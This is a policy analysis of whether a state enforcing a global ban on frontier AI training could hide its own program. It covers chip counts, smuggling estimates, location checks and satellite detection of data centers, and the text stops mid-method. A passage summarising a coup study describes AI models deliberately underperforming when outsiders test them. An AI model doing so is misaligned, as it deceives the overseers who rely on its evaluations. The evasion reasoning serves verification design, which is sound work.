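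Plan A's reliance on plentiful legal computing creates another problem. Tom Davidson, whose criticism Larsen discusses, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly redirect them to the most dangerous research if the rules against it broke down. Between rivals, this is mainly a danger after the deal collapses. But a state that controls the chip supply and runs or supervises the legal data centers might redirect some of their chips while the rules are still officially in force, without building an undeclared site.

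Governments may also be more likely to know about efficient algorithms. Responding to a proposal to station Chinese officials and researchers in American AI laboratories and vice versa, one commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan noted that both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, even if nobody published it. Each could then secretly run many superintelligent systems. A state that controls the chip supply would be in the same position, but without another government's staff in its laboratories.

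How far the model fails depends on how completely the state controls the chip supply. If the United States led a worldwide limit on training, TSMC would have its own production records in Taiwan, and SK Hynix would have records in South Korea of how much memory it had shipped. American officials could not alter those records without help. Taiwan and South Korea could compare them with the number of chips at declared sites. That could restore some of the limit on secret training that rival auditors provide in Plan A, but only if the two governments were willing to challenge the United States.

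## The view that the state enforcing the rules could hide a large program

A state that controls the supply of AI chips employs the auditors whom a smuggler would have to evade. On this view, it could therefore run a program as large as a legal frontier developer's, and would mainly have to conceal what the program was doing.

The argument combines points from writers who worry that companies might automate their research in secret, that leaders might use AI to seize power, or that both main parties to a treaty could break it. None of these writers claims that a state enforcing a ban on frontier training could carry out such training unnoticed. That conclusion is an inference from their work.

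### Getting chips and buildings lawfully

Smuggling leaves evidence because it breaks someone else's rules. According to Epoch AI, indictments and investigative reporting suggest that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. A state that decides where chips go doesn't need to smuggle them, and a shipment to one of its own agencies would look like any other government purchase.

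*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one way the United States might gain control of the chip supply. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government claimed enough chips for a single national project, it would effectively ban anyone else from training a frontier model. It is disputable whether the act would allow this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an acknowledged project, not a secret one.

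The state might not need to hide buildings either. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia announced that they would install 100,000 GPUs, Nvidia's AI chips, for federal and national security work, some of it classified. Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, reports that they will run on secure Amazon infrastructure. Even if each were no faster than an H100, together they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days and would make up 0.5% of today's 20 million H100-equivalents. That share is within the 0.1–1.4% that the AI Futures Project thinks China could divert in secret, although this installation was announced publicly.

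*CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a second project. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, would work with the defense contractor Leidos to put its AI cloud inside secure data centers for American intelligence and defense agencies. Both projects show that a large AI site can be lawful, publicly known and closed to outsiders, though neither is evidence of covert training.

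China has comparable sites. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres near Beijing could house a secret AI data center, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of one. This is speculative, but the same reasoning applies to any military base, because outsiders already accept that the owner has a reason to keep them out.

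### Who follows up a suspicion

A state that controls the chip supply would also know which sensors exist and what they can detect. In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the national project would develop technology for verifying international agreements, including controls built into chips. Hastings-Woodhouse presents this as a safety feature, but it would also mean that the organization training the most advanced AI understood the inspectors' tools better than anyone else.

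American model testing already combines some of these roles. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a key part in the government's voluntary testing program. Its deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency also uses frontier AI itself. It is experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One (2026).

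The public may also be losing access to some test results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. The letter also notes that an executive order of June 2, 2026 calls for a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. These tests are for models that companies have already built, so they are only a loose analogy for inspections under a ban. But the example shows how one government can come to hold the test results, decide who sees them and use the same technology.

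Besides denying outsiders access to reports, this arrangement lowers their chance of detecting a banned run. In the earlier example, two independent channels could reveal a banned run inside a declared site, which gave a 51% chance of detection per year. If one of them reports only to the controlling state, the chance for everyone else falls to 30%, because the state's inspectors can ignore a tip without foreign governments learning of it.

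The state's own legislature may also have trouble detecting a secret program. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that even basic information about the Pentagon's AI systems is often hidden from Congress and the public.

### A program with few people in it

Even a lawful site needs staff, any of whom could reveal the program. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay mainly about companies, argues that AI could greatly reduce this risk. An AI company that began an intelligence explosion today would need many employees who knew about it, and hundreds of people rarely keep a secret. If AI systems did most of the research, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. These AI workers could not leave the site, and the company could monitor everything they wrote.

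A rough calculation shows why the number of people who know about the program matters. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, exposure within a year is almost certain. With 50, the chance is 39% over a year and about 12% over three months.

The essay also argues that construction would give outsiders little warning. The company would have built most of its data centers before the explosion began, and data centers running AI researchers would look very similar to ones serving customers. If the process took only a few months, the public might not understand what was happening in time. An employee who raised the alarm might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do, although a commenter replied that internal papers or logs of the AI's work could be convincing.

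The essay acknowledges that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, that the energy use would be difficult to hide, and that companies need investors and perhaps customers. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

The argument is stronger when applied to a government, because a state would not need investors or customers. According to the essay, the project would likely cost $10–100 billion, and the United States could find the money. But the essay also predicts that a government willing to pay would want to secure the project and learn more about it, so parts of the government and the public would know something about it. The essay therefore makes a weaker claim about secret state programs than the composite argument does.

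Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the same possibility inside a government. Heads of state could demand access to the most capable AI on national security grounds, and employees would find it hard to stop them. Once AI could do the research, a small group might keep developing better models without involving anyone else. The group could also conceal the models' abilities, for instance by having a model deliberately underperform when outsiders tested it.

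Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a single centralized project would make this worse. If the project were far ahead, no outside body would have the expertise to check its work, and its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might be compromised. They are writing about the use of AI that surpasses top human experts to seize power, and they do not discuss how a state might evade a training ban that it enforces on others.

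Finnveden came closer to that question in a comment on the AI Futures Project's plan. He expected the American and Chinese governments to be able to build "covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders", but he did not estimate how large the projects could be. He is the commenter mentioned earlier who warned that two governments with staff in each other's laboratories would both learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. He also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two sources do not support the view independently.

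The argument about small teams also depends on when a ban begins. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research, so that a covert program would have to start with human researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor through interviews and intelligence work. If the ban came too late, AI systems that could do the research would already exist, and the controlling state might be the only party free to use them.

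### One nation, two powers or an agency

How much a state that controls the chip supply could hide depends on who else shares that control. None of these writers compares all three cases, so the comparison below is an inference.

| | One nation | Two powers | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the chips | One government | Each government, with the other watching | The agency, under its members' rules |
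| Likeliest place for a hidden program | A lawful security site | A military site with lighter inspections | The agency's own data centers |
| Outsiders with the best view | Foreign suppliers and intelligence services | Each other | Member governments and their citizens on the staff |
| What might keep them quiet | Dependence on the nation for chips or defense | A deal to tolerate both programs | Pressure from the host country or senior officials |

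A single state that controlled the whole chip supply chain would have the most freedom to hide a large program, because it could decide how many chips to make, where to send them and which complaints to investigate. Other governments could still spy on it, but they would have no right to enter its sites or see its records.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Both would therefore have a strong reason to keep looking for them. If both had the efficient algorithm that worried Finnveden, the deal might survive only if each government was so afraid of losing control of superintelligent systems that it refused to run them, even knowing that the other could. Finnveden called this "not impossible" but a much harder condition to meet than the deal had required before.

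Governments that detected a possible violation would also have to decide how to treat it. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objected that it explains in detail how governments would see all computing but has no procedures for making decisions. Two powers that could see each other's chips might still disagree about whether a military project was an acceptable exception.

An international agency with its own computing power would be allowed to train advanced models, so it might instead hide training beyond its mandate. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project of this kind as one possible condition for eventually lifting the ban. The agency would probably employ people from many countries, some of whom would report home, and its member states would control its budget. However, if it were the only organization still doing frontier research, its member states might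 lack the expertise to judge what it was doing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see the same problem in a single national project.

### Borders, exemptions and officials

The whole supply chain is hard for one state to control because it crosses borders, and TSMC's records in Taiwan would show roughly how many chips were made. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends supporting the compute supply chain in several countries so that no one government can decide everything. Building a self-sufficient chain would be slow. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for a secure national effort, says essential infrastructure takes years to obtain.

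This is a good reply to the claim that a state could make chips disappear, if the foreign records are honest and complete. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a state could send chips to a lawful site and lie about their use, because TSMC's records would match the number of chips in the building.

Large exemptions would attract attention, too. Doing a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days takes 290,000 H100s, or about 1.5% of the world's current computing power. Other governments would probably ask why a security agency needed that much while everyone else was under a ban, and so would independent researchers, including the Epoch AI team featured in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

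American agencies do not seem to have had such spare capacity in early 2026. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that a shortage of chips on classified networks had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test and use new AI. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this could change. A secret site could still exist without appearing in announcements or news reports, and the new federal data centers will ease the shortage.

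Officials also leak information, and some have a duty to object. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a national project a board with legal authority from Congress, internal auditors and a protected channel for dissent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want representatives of all major parties to receive information about the most capable systems. A leader could try to remove these checks, but the three argue that this would be harder once other powerful people relied on them. Removing the checks might also be a warning sign to outsiders.

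### What would have to be true

For a controlling state to hide a large program at a lawful site, three claims would have to hold together:

1. The state can send about 29,000 to 290,000 H100s, enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, to sites closed to outsiders. Other governments either fail to count these chips or accept the official reason for them.
2. Outsiders who know about a site cannot tell that it is training a frontier model instead of doing its declared work.
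3. Nobody who knows the truth gives outsiders convincing evidence before the program has achieved its aim.

If only the first claim fails, because outsiders can count every chip and insist on an explanation, the state would have to keep its program within the computing power that other governments would exempt. If the second fails, it would need an undeclared site and have to hide the chips, buildings and power supply much as a smuggler would. If the third fails, even perfect control of the supply chain would not keep the program secret.

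## Whether outsiders can check the count of chips

A 100-day training run of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP takes 29,000 to 290,000 H100s. To rule out a hidden stock of that size, other governments need to count the world's supply of chips accurately enough to notice that many missing.

### The chip balance

The count works like a stocktake. Outsiders estimate how many chips the factories have made, then subtract the chips they can find and the chips that have worn out:

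Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips at known sites − chips retired

A positive remainder doesn't prove that anyone is hiding chips, because it also includes chips in a warehouse or on a ship. Error is a bigger problem, because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers, and a slight mistake in one of them can be larger than the remainder itself.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose outsiders are wrong by 1% about how many chips the factories made:

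- 1% of 22 million = 220,000 chips
- 220,000 × 3.4×10^21 FLOP ≈ 7.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days

That is one and a half times the training run for Grok 4. An error of 1% is also within the range that the AI Futures Project thinks China could divert.

The other terms add errors of their own. Suppose outsiders find 20 million chips, with a standard error (the typical size of a mistake) of 100,000. They believe that another 1.5 million have retired, with a standard error of 75,000. Half a million chips are then unaccounted for. If the 1% is also a standard error and the three errors are independent, they combine to

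√(220,000² + 100,000² + 75,000²) ≈ 253,000

Even if nobody had hidden any chips, a gap of 500,000 or more would appear about one time in 40. A gap that large would justify a closer search, but a government accused of hiding chips on that basis could plausibly attribute it to errors in the count.

### What nuclear inspectors do with the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, has used this kind of balance for decades. The state and the plant operator keep the books, and inspectors take their own measurements to test them. The IAEA calls the remainder "material unaccounted for" and compares it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

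The method works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its figure can be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even an owner with full access can lose track of some of its plutonium. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium balance in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 of the 111.4 tonnes that the country had made or acquired, or 350 significant quantities. The department mostly blamed imprecise measurements and records.

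For chips, a significant quantity would be the number needed for a training run that outsiders want to prevent. The count must be accurate enough to detect the loss of that many chips. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of catching a real loss, they can rely on the balance only when the loss is at least 3.3 times the standard error.

| Hidden run | H100s for 100 days | Share of 22 million | Largest standard error that would still reveal it |
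|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.0013% | 88 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.13% | 8,800 chips |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 1.3% | 88,000 chips |

If the standard error is 253,000 chips, as in the example, outsiders could reliably notice a loss only if it reached about 830,000 chips, which is enough for nearly three training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

Chips are in one respect easier to count than plutonium, which inspectors have to weigh and sample because it moves through a plant as liquid and powder. Chips are separate objects, so inspectors who can enter a building and read serial numbers could in principle count them exactly. Large errors arise when outsiders lack that access and must infer the number from other evidence.

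Chips are harder to count than plutonium in other ways. They wear out, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and the stock of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the 22 million chips of late 2025 would grow to about 57 million by the end of 2026. A 1% error in the count would then be 570,000 chips, while a 10^26 FLOP training run would still need only 29,000.

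### How good the public count is

Nobody outside the industry has a list of every chip made. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers the number from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, the researchers split the reported revenue among chip models and divide each model's share by its estimated price. In most of their intervals, the high end is about twice the low end. They are most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some totals, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which the evidence is mostly indirect. Some of these errors should cancel out in the world total, but even a 10% error in that total would be 2.2 million chips, ten times the error in the example.

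The count of chips at known sites is much less complete. Epoch AI's map of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Researchers know more about who owns the chips, but the ownership figures put a significant minority in a category called "Other" and leave out smuggled chips and unsold stock. For China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures on known computing clusters as lower bounds.

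Chips in storage can also distort the balance. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were stored in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile was twice what a 10^27 FLOP training run needs.

Retirements now have little effect on the count, because most chips are newer than the three to six years that Epoch AI gives as a chip's typical life. But if a ban stopped production, retirements would become the largest change in the stock. If chips lasted five years, about 4.4 million of 22 million would be retired each year, and a 5% error in that number would add 220,000 chips to the uncertainty annually. Inspectors would need to watch old chips being destroyed instead of accepting a list.

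### Four years of counting China's chips

Outsiders have had the most practice counting chips in China. Since the US export controls of 2022, American officials, journalists and researchers have tried to estimate how many restricted chips enter the country.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, but said it could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It extrapolated these figures from known cases. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s.

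Epoch AI's estimate of April 2026 runs through the end of 2025 and approaches the number from two directions:

1. **Diversion.** The researchers added up public allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted these because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. The median is 530,000.
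2. **Resale.** They multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median is 700,000.

They then ran simulations that drew random values for every uncertain input, and combined the two results. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

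The estimate from the diversion side depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of it, a rate based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really arrived, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at a rate of 10%. The estimates from both directions agree, which is some reassurance, though less than it seems, because the same chips may appear in both.

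New cases can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a single indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report, based on two unnamed sources, that one network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. By comparison, all the diversion cases in Epoch AI's database totaled about 157,000 chips, though some of those cases may involve the same network.

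| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents smuggled, 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | All computing power available to China | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
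| ChinaTalk, demand side | All computing power available to China | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |

ChinaTalk's two totals appear to match closely. Aqib Zakaria estimated supply by adding about 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally, 452,000 that were smuggled in, 904,000 made by Chinese companies and just over a million that Chinese users rent abroad. Nick Corvino estimated demand, meaning how much work the chips were doing. They did not compare numbers until both had finished.

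However, only a fifth of the demand-side estimate comes from workloads that Corvino could identify, which need about 558,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's calculation. He reached the total of 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the fleet is in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. He drew that percentage from conversations and other people's estimates. Changing it to 19% would add about 147,000 chips, enough for five separate 10^26 FLOP runs. Corvino says that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

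A reader of the supply-side article suggested checking the count against a Chinese official's statement that the country had 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's count of 1.8 million excluding rented chips. If the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000.

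Outsiders can also lose track of chips when the buyer hides its identity. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to buy from TSMC more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of AI chips. IFP thought Huawei's stockpiles might be enough for around a million of its 910C chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that is about 770,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. TSMC knew how many dies it had made but was wrong about who was buying them, so even a perfect production count would not have exposed the purchase.

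From these estimates, outsiders can tell that hundreds of thousands of chips have gone missing, but not whether the number is 300,000 or 1.5 million. Anyone trying to enforce a treaty would therefore be uncertain about more chips than a frontier training program uses.

### When the suspect keeps the books

Much of the evidence on China comes from US indictments and American companies' accounts. If the United States were the state controlling the chip supply, other governments would have to rely on records the United States does not hold.

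| Record | Who holds it outside the United States | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine sales | ASML, in the Netherlands | How many advanced chip plants exist | Where a plant's chips go |
| Wafer starts | TSMC, in Taiwan | The most dies a plant could make | How many dies work; output in Arizona |
| Memory shipments | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea | The most chips that anyone could finish | Micron's output; stockpiles; the type of chip |
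| Customs data | Trading partners | Chips that cross a border | Chips that stay in the country |
| Company accounts | Foreign suppliers and investors | Chips sold at known prices | Chips the state takes outside normal sales |

Lithography sales are good for ruling out a secret chip industry, because only ASML makes the most advanced machines, but they can't reveal a secret training program, because a single machine can make far more chips than one training run needs. Suppose a machine exposes 150 wafers (the silicon discs from which dies are cut) an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to expose each wafer 20 times. It can then handle about 50,000 wafers a year. At around 60 large dies per wafer, that is up to three million dies, a hundred times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs.

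Wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production, give a tighter limit, but outsiders also need the yield, the share of dies that work, and they often disagree about it. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* rejected claims that the yield at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was only 10%, and reported a density of about 0.14 defects, a figure usually given per square centimeter. For a large die of 8 cm², the simplest yield formula then gives e^(−0.14×8) ≈ 33%. A wafer holds at most 60 such dies, so about 20 would work at a 33% yield and six at 10%. Someone who knew the wafer starts exactly would still be uncertain about the number of working chips by a factor of about three, but would know that it could not exceed 60 per wafer.

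Memory is a useful cross-check because every leading AI chip needs it, but the amount of memory in a chip doesn't show how fast the chip is. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have plenty of memory but little arithmetic power, and that together they equal only 224,000 H100s. Memory can also be stockpiled, so what ships in one year may go into chips made in another. Huawei bought a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect, according to IFP.

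Comparing two countries' customs records works better than reading either alone. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. An even earlier sign appeared in Taiwan's figures, which show computer exports to Malaysia of $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

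The Malaysian gap was visible partly because China recorded the goods on arrival. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so its customs service had little reason to leave them out. A state that controlled the chip supply and wanted to train AI in secret would have a strong motive to omit them, and chips already inside its borders would not appear in customs data.

Suppliers' records also tend to end at the first buyer. In November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips turned up in a Shanghai data center. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identified the Taiwanese company Gigabyte as the rack's maker. Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026).

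A finished model may also contain evidence of the chips its developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. Such traces can show which chips a developer used, but not how many it owns. Outsiders also need to examine the model to find them, and a covert program would not release its model.

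The choice of auditor matters as much as the records. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited its customer Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, enough for a 3.8×10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had identified "substantially" all of the chips. But as Grunewald notes, Nvidia has not said how many it found there, and two of the eight data center operators it said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

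Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, adds that Nvidia said it had cut the company off in 2025, while Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports. Outsiders cannot confirm whether every chip is where it should be, because the seller did the counting and has not published the count. They would be in the same position if a state audited its own chips.

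### Who learns where a chip is

Chips that report their own location could replace much of this guesswork. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspection and ping-based verification were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Ping-based verification caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection in all of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated.

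In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,000 km away. Interference can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a quick reply from the right chip is good evidence that it is nearby.

With that precision, location checks can reveal that chips have left a country, which is what export enforcement needs. They can show, for example, that a chip is in Malaysia and not in Shanghai. They are much weaker against a state that hides chips on its own territory, because they cannot distinguish a declared site in Texas from an undeclared one 50 km away.

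American policy has the same gap. The proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced chips that go to foreign countries, but not on chips that stay in the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's version, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would choose how to check the chips. Congress is considering the bill for the annual defense act. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told a congressman that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

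Nvidia is now going further by itself and will make tracking of its chips mandatory worldwide, under a team of former government officials, according to Galluccio's *NVIDIA traccerà le GPU in tutto il mondo dopo il caso Megaspeed* (2026). American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In each case the information goes to an American company or agency, so if the United States were the controlling state, it would know where everyone else's chips were without revealing anything new about its own.

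Outsiders could use the same technology if they ran their own timing servers and had their own copy of a registry of every chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central registry, although it proposes this for regulators rather than rival governments. Outsiders would also need some assurance that the state had no copies of the secret keys that chips use to identify themselves, since it could use them to fake replies without the chips. And a government would probably refuse to let its military's chips answer foreign servers. If those chips were exempt, their failure to respond would no longer be suspicious.

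Even a shared system would show where chips are, but not what they are being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

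## What buildings, power and heat reveal from a distance

A 1% error in estimating the world's chip production could hide 220,000 H100s, which would draw about 330 MW during training, including cooling. Satellites could photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment these chips would need, but the public evidence suggests that other governments would be much better at measuring a known site than at finding a secret one.

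### What each sign measures

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means more detail.

| Sign | What it measures | Resolution that shows it | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Start date, floor area, pace of work | 10 m | Warehouses, factories |
| Substations and power lines | The most power the site can take from the grid | 50 cm | Smelters, factories, neighboring sites |
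| Cooling towers and chillers | How much heat the site can remove | 30–50 cm | Ordinary data centers, factories |
| Heat in infrared | Which equipment is running | 3.5 m | Any busy industrial site |
| Water vapor and turning fans | Whether the cooling is on | About 30 cm | Power plants, factories |
| Turbines and generators | Power made on site | 50 cm | Power plants, ordinary data centers |

Construction is the easiest stage to see, because it changes a wide area over many months. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 m resolution, can show land clearing and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* combined them with sharper images to follow a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier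 that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

Satellite images thus showed that a company had exaggerated its progress at a site it had announced. Images from May 2024, five months before the announcement, had also shown two construction yards there, but nothing in them indicated that a data center was coming. Even a finished data hall can look like a warehouse, although a warehouse usually has trucks and loading bays around its edges. Images taken before the roof goes on may be more useful, because the foundations can show where the rows of computers will stand.

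Substations, which lower the voltage of grid power for use on site, limit how much power a data center can draw. At Colossus, the local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 MW. Another substation on the site was about the same size, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity, and the utility's later plans matched that estimate. But some countries put substations indoors, and other industries need just as much electricity. Bahrain's aluminum smelter uses 1.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

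Grid records would show how much power a site uses. Wasil and colleagues suggest that outsiders could get these records through espionage or put their own measuring devices on the grid, and think that detecting smaller violations would require more precise methods. But a state that controls the chip supply could order the utilities that hold the records to keep a site's consumption secret.

Cooling equipment is more distinctive than a power supply. A rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The equipment that removes the resulting heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Cooling towers have a few fans several meters across, while air-cooled chillers look like long boxes with many small fans. Analysts can count the small fans only in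 images with a resolution finer than about 30 cm.

Infrared images can show whether the equipment is running. Until recently, civilian thermal satellites were too coarse for this. Landsat-8 has a thermal resolution of 100 m, so a bank of chillers 10 m square fills a hundredth of a pixel. If the chillers are 10°C warmer than their surroundings, they raise the pixel's reading by about 0.1°C, which is easy to miss. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m, so the same chillers would fill about eight of its pixels.

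An image that SatVu (2025) released before that launch shows how much this detail can reveal. It covers a large site in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 m, and shows which chillers and transformers are hot and which parts of the site are dormant. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in praising them, but a verifier would want to see this difference between active and idle equipment. However, the site is a bitcoin mine, and its specialized chips cannot train an AI model. Heat alone can show that the site is using a lot of electricity, but not what the electricity is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for a steady temperature as well, since data centers may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips never stop. A refinery may do the same, so a steady temperature would not be enough to identify a data center.

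Water and fuel are weaker signs, but they can confirm the others. A 44 MW site, the size needed for a 10^26 FLOP run, would lose about 1.6 million liters of water a day if it removed all its heat by evaporation. If it made its own electricity from diesel at 40% efficiency, it would burn about 260,000 liters a day, enough to fill roughly nine tanker trucks. A gas pipeline would replace the trucks, but the turbines would still be visible. In Memphis, residents and campaigners learned from aerial photographs that xAI had 35 gas turbines at Colossus when it had sought permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

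### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

The most thorough public test of these methods is Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers, launched in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers start with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. If these sources give only a county or city, the researchers search satellite images of the area for cleared land, and then for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which rarely occur together at a warehouse or factory.

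For example, a New York Times report led the team to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. The researchers learned that some were in Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land there, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

Once they have found a site, they estimate its power from the cooling equipment. They identify the type of unit, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the capacity of each unit, and two formulas turn this into power:

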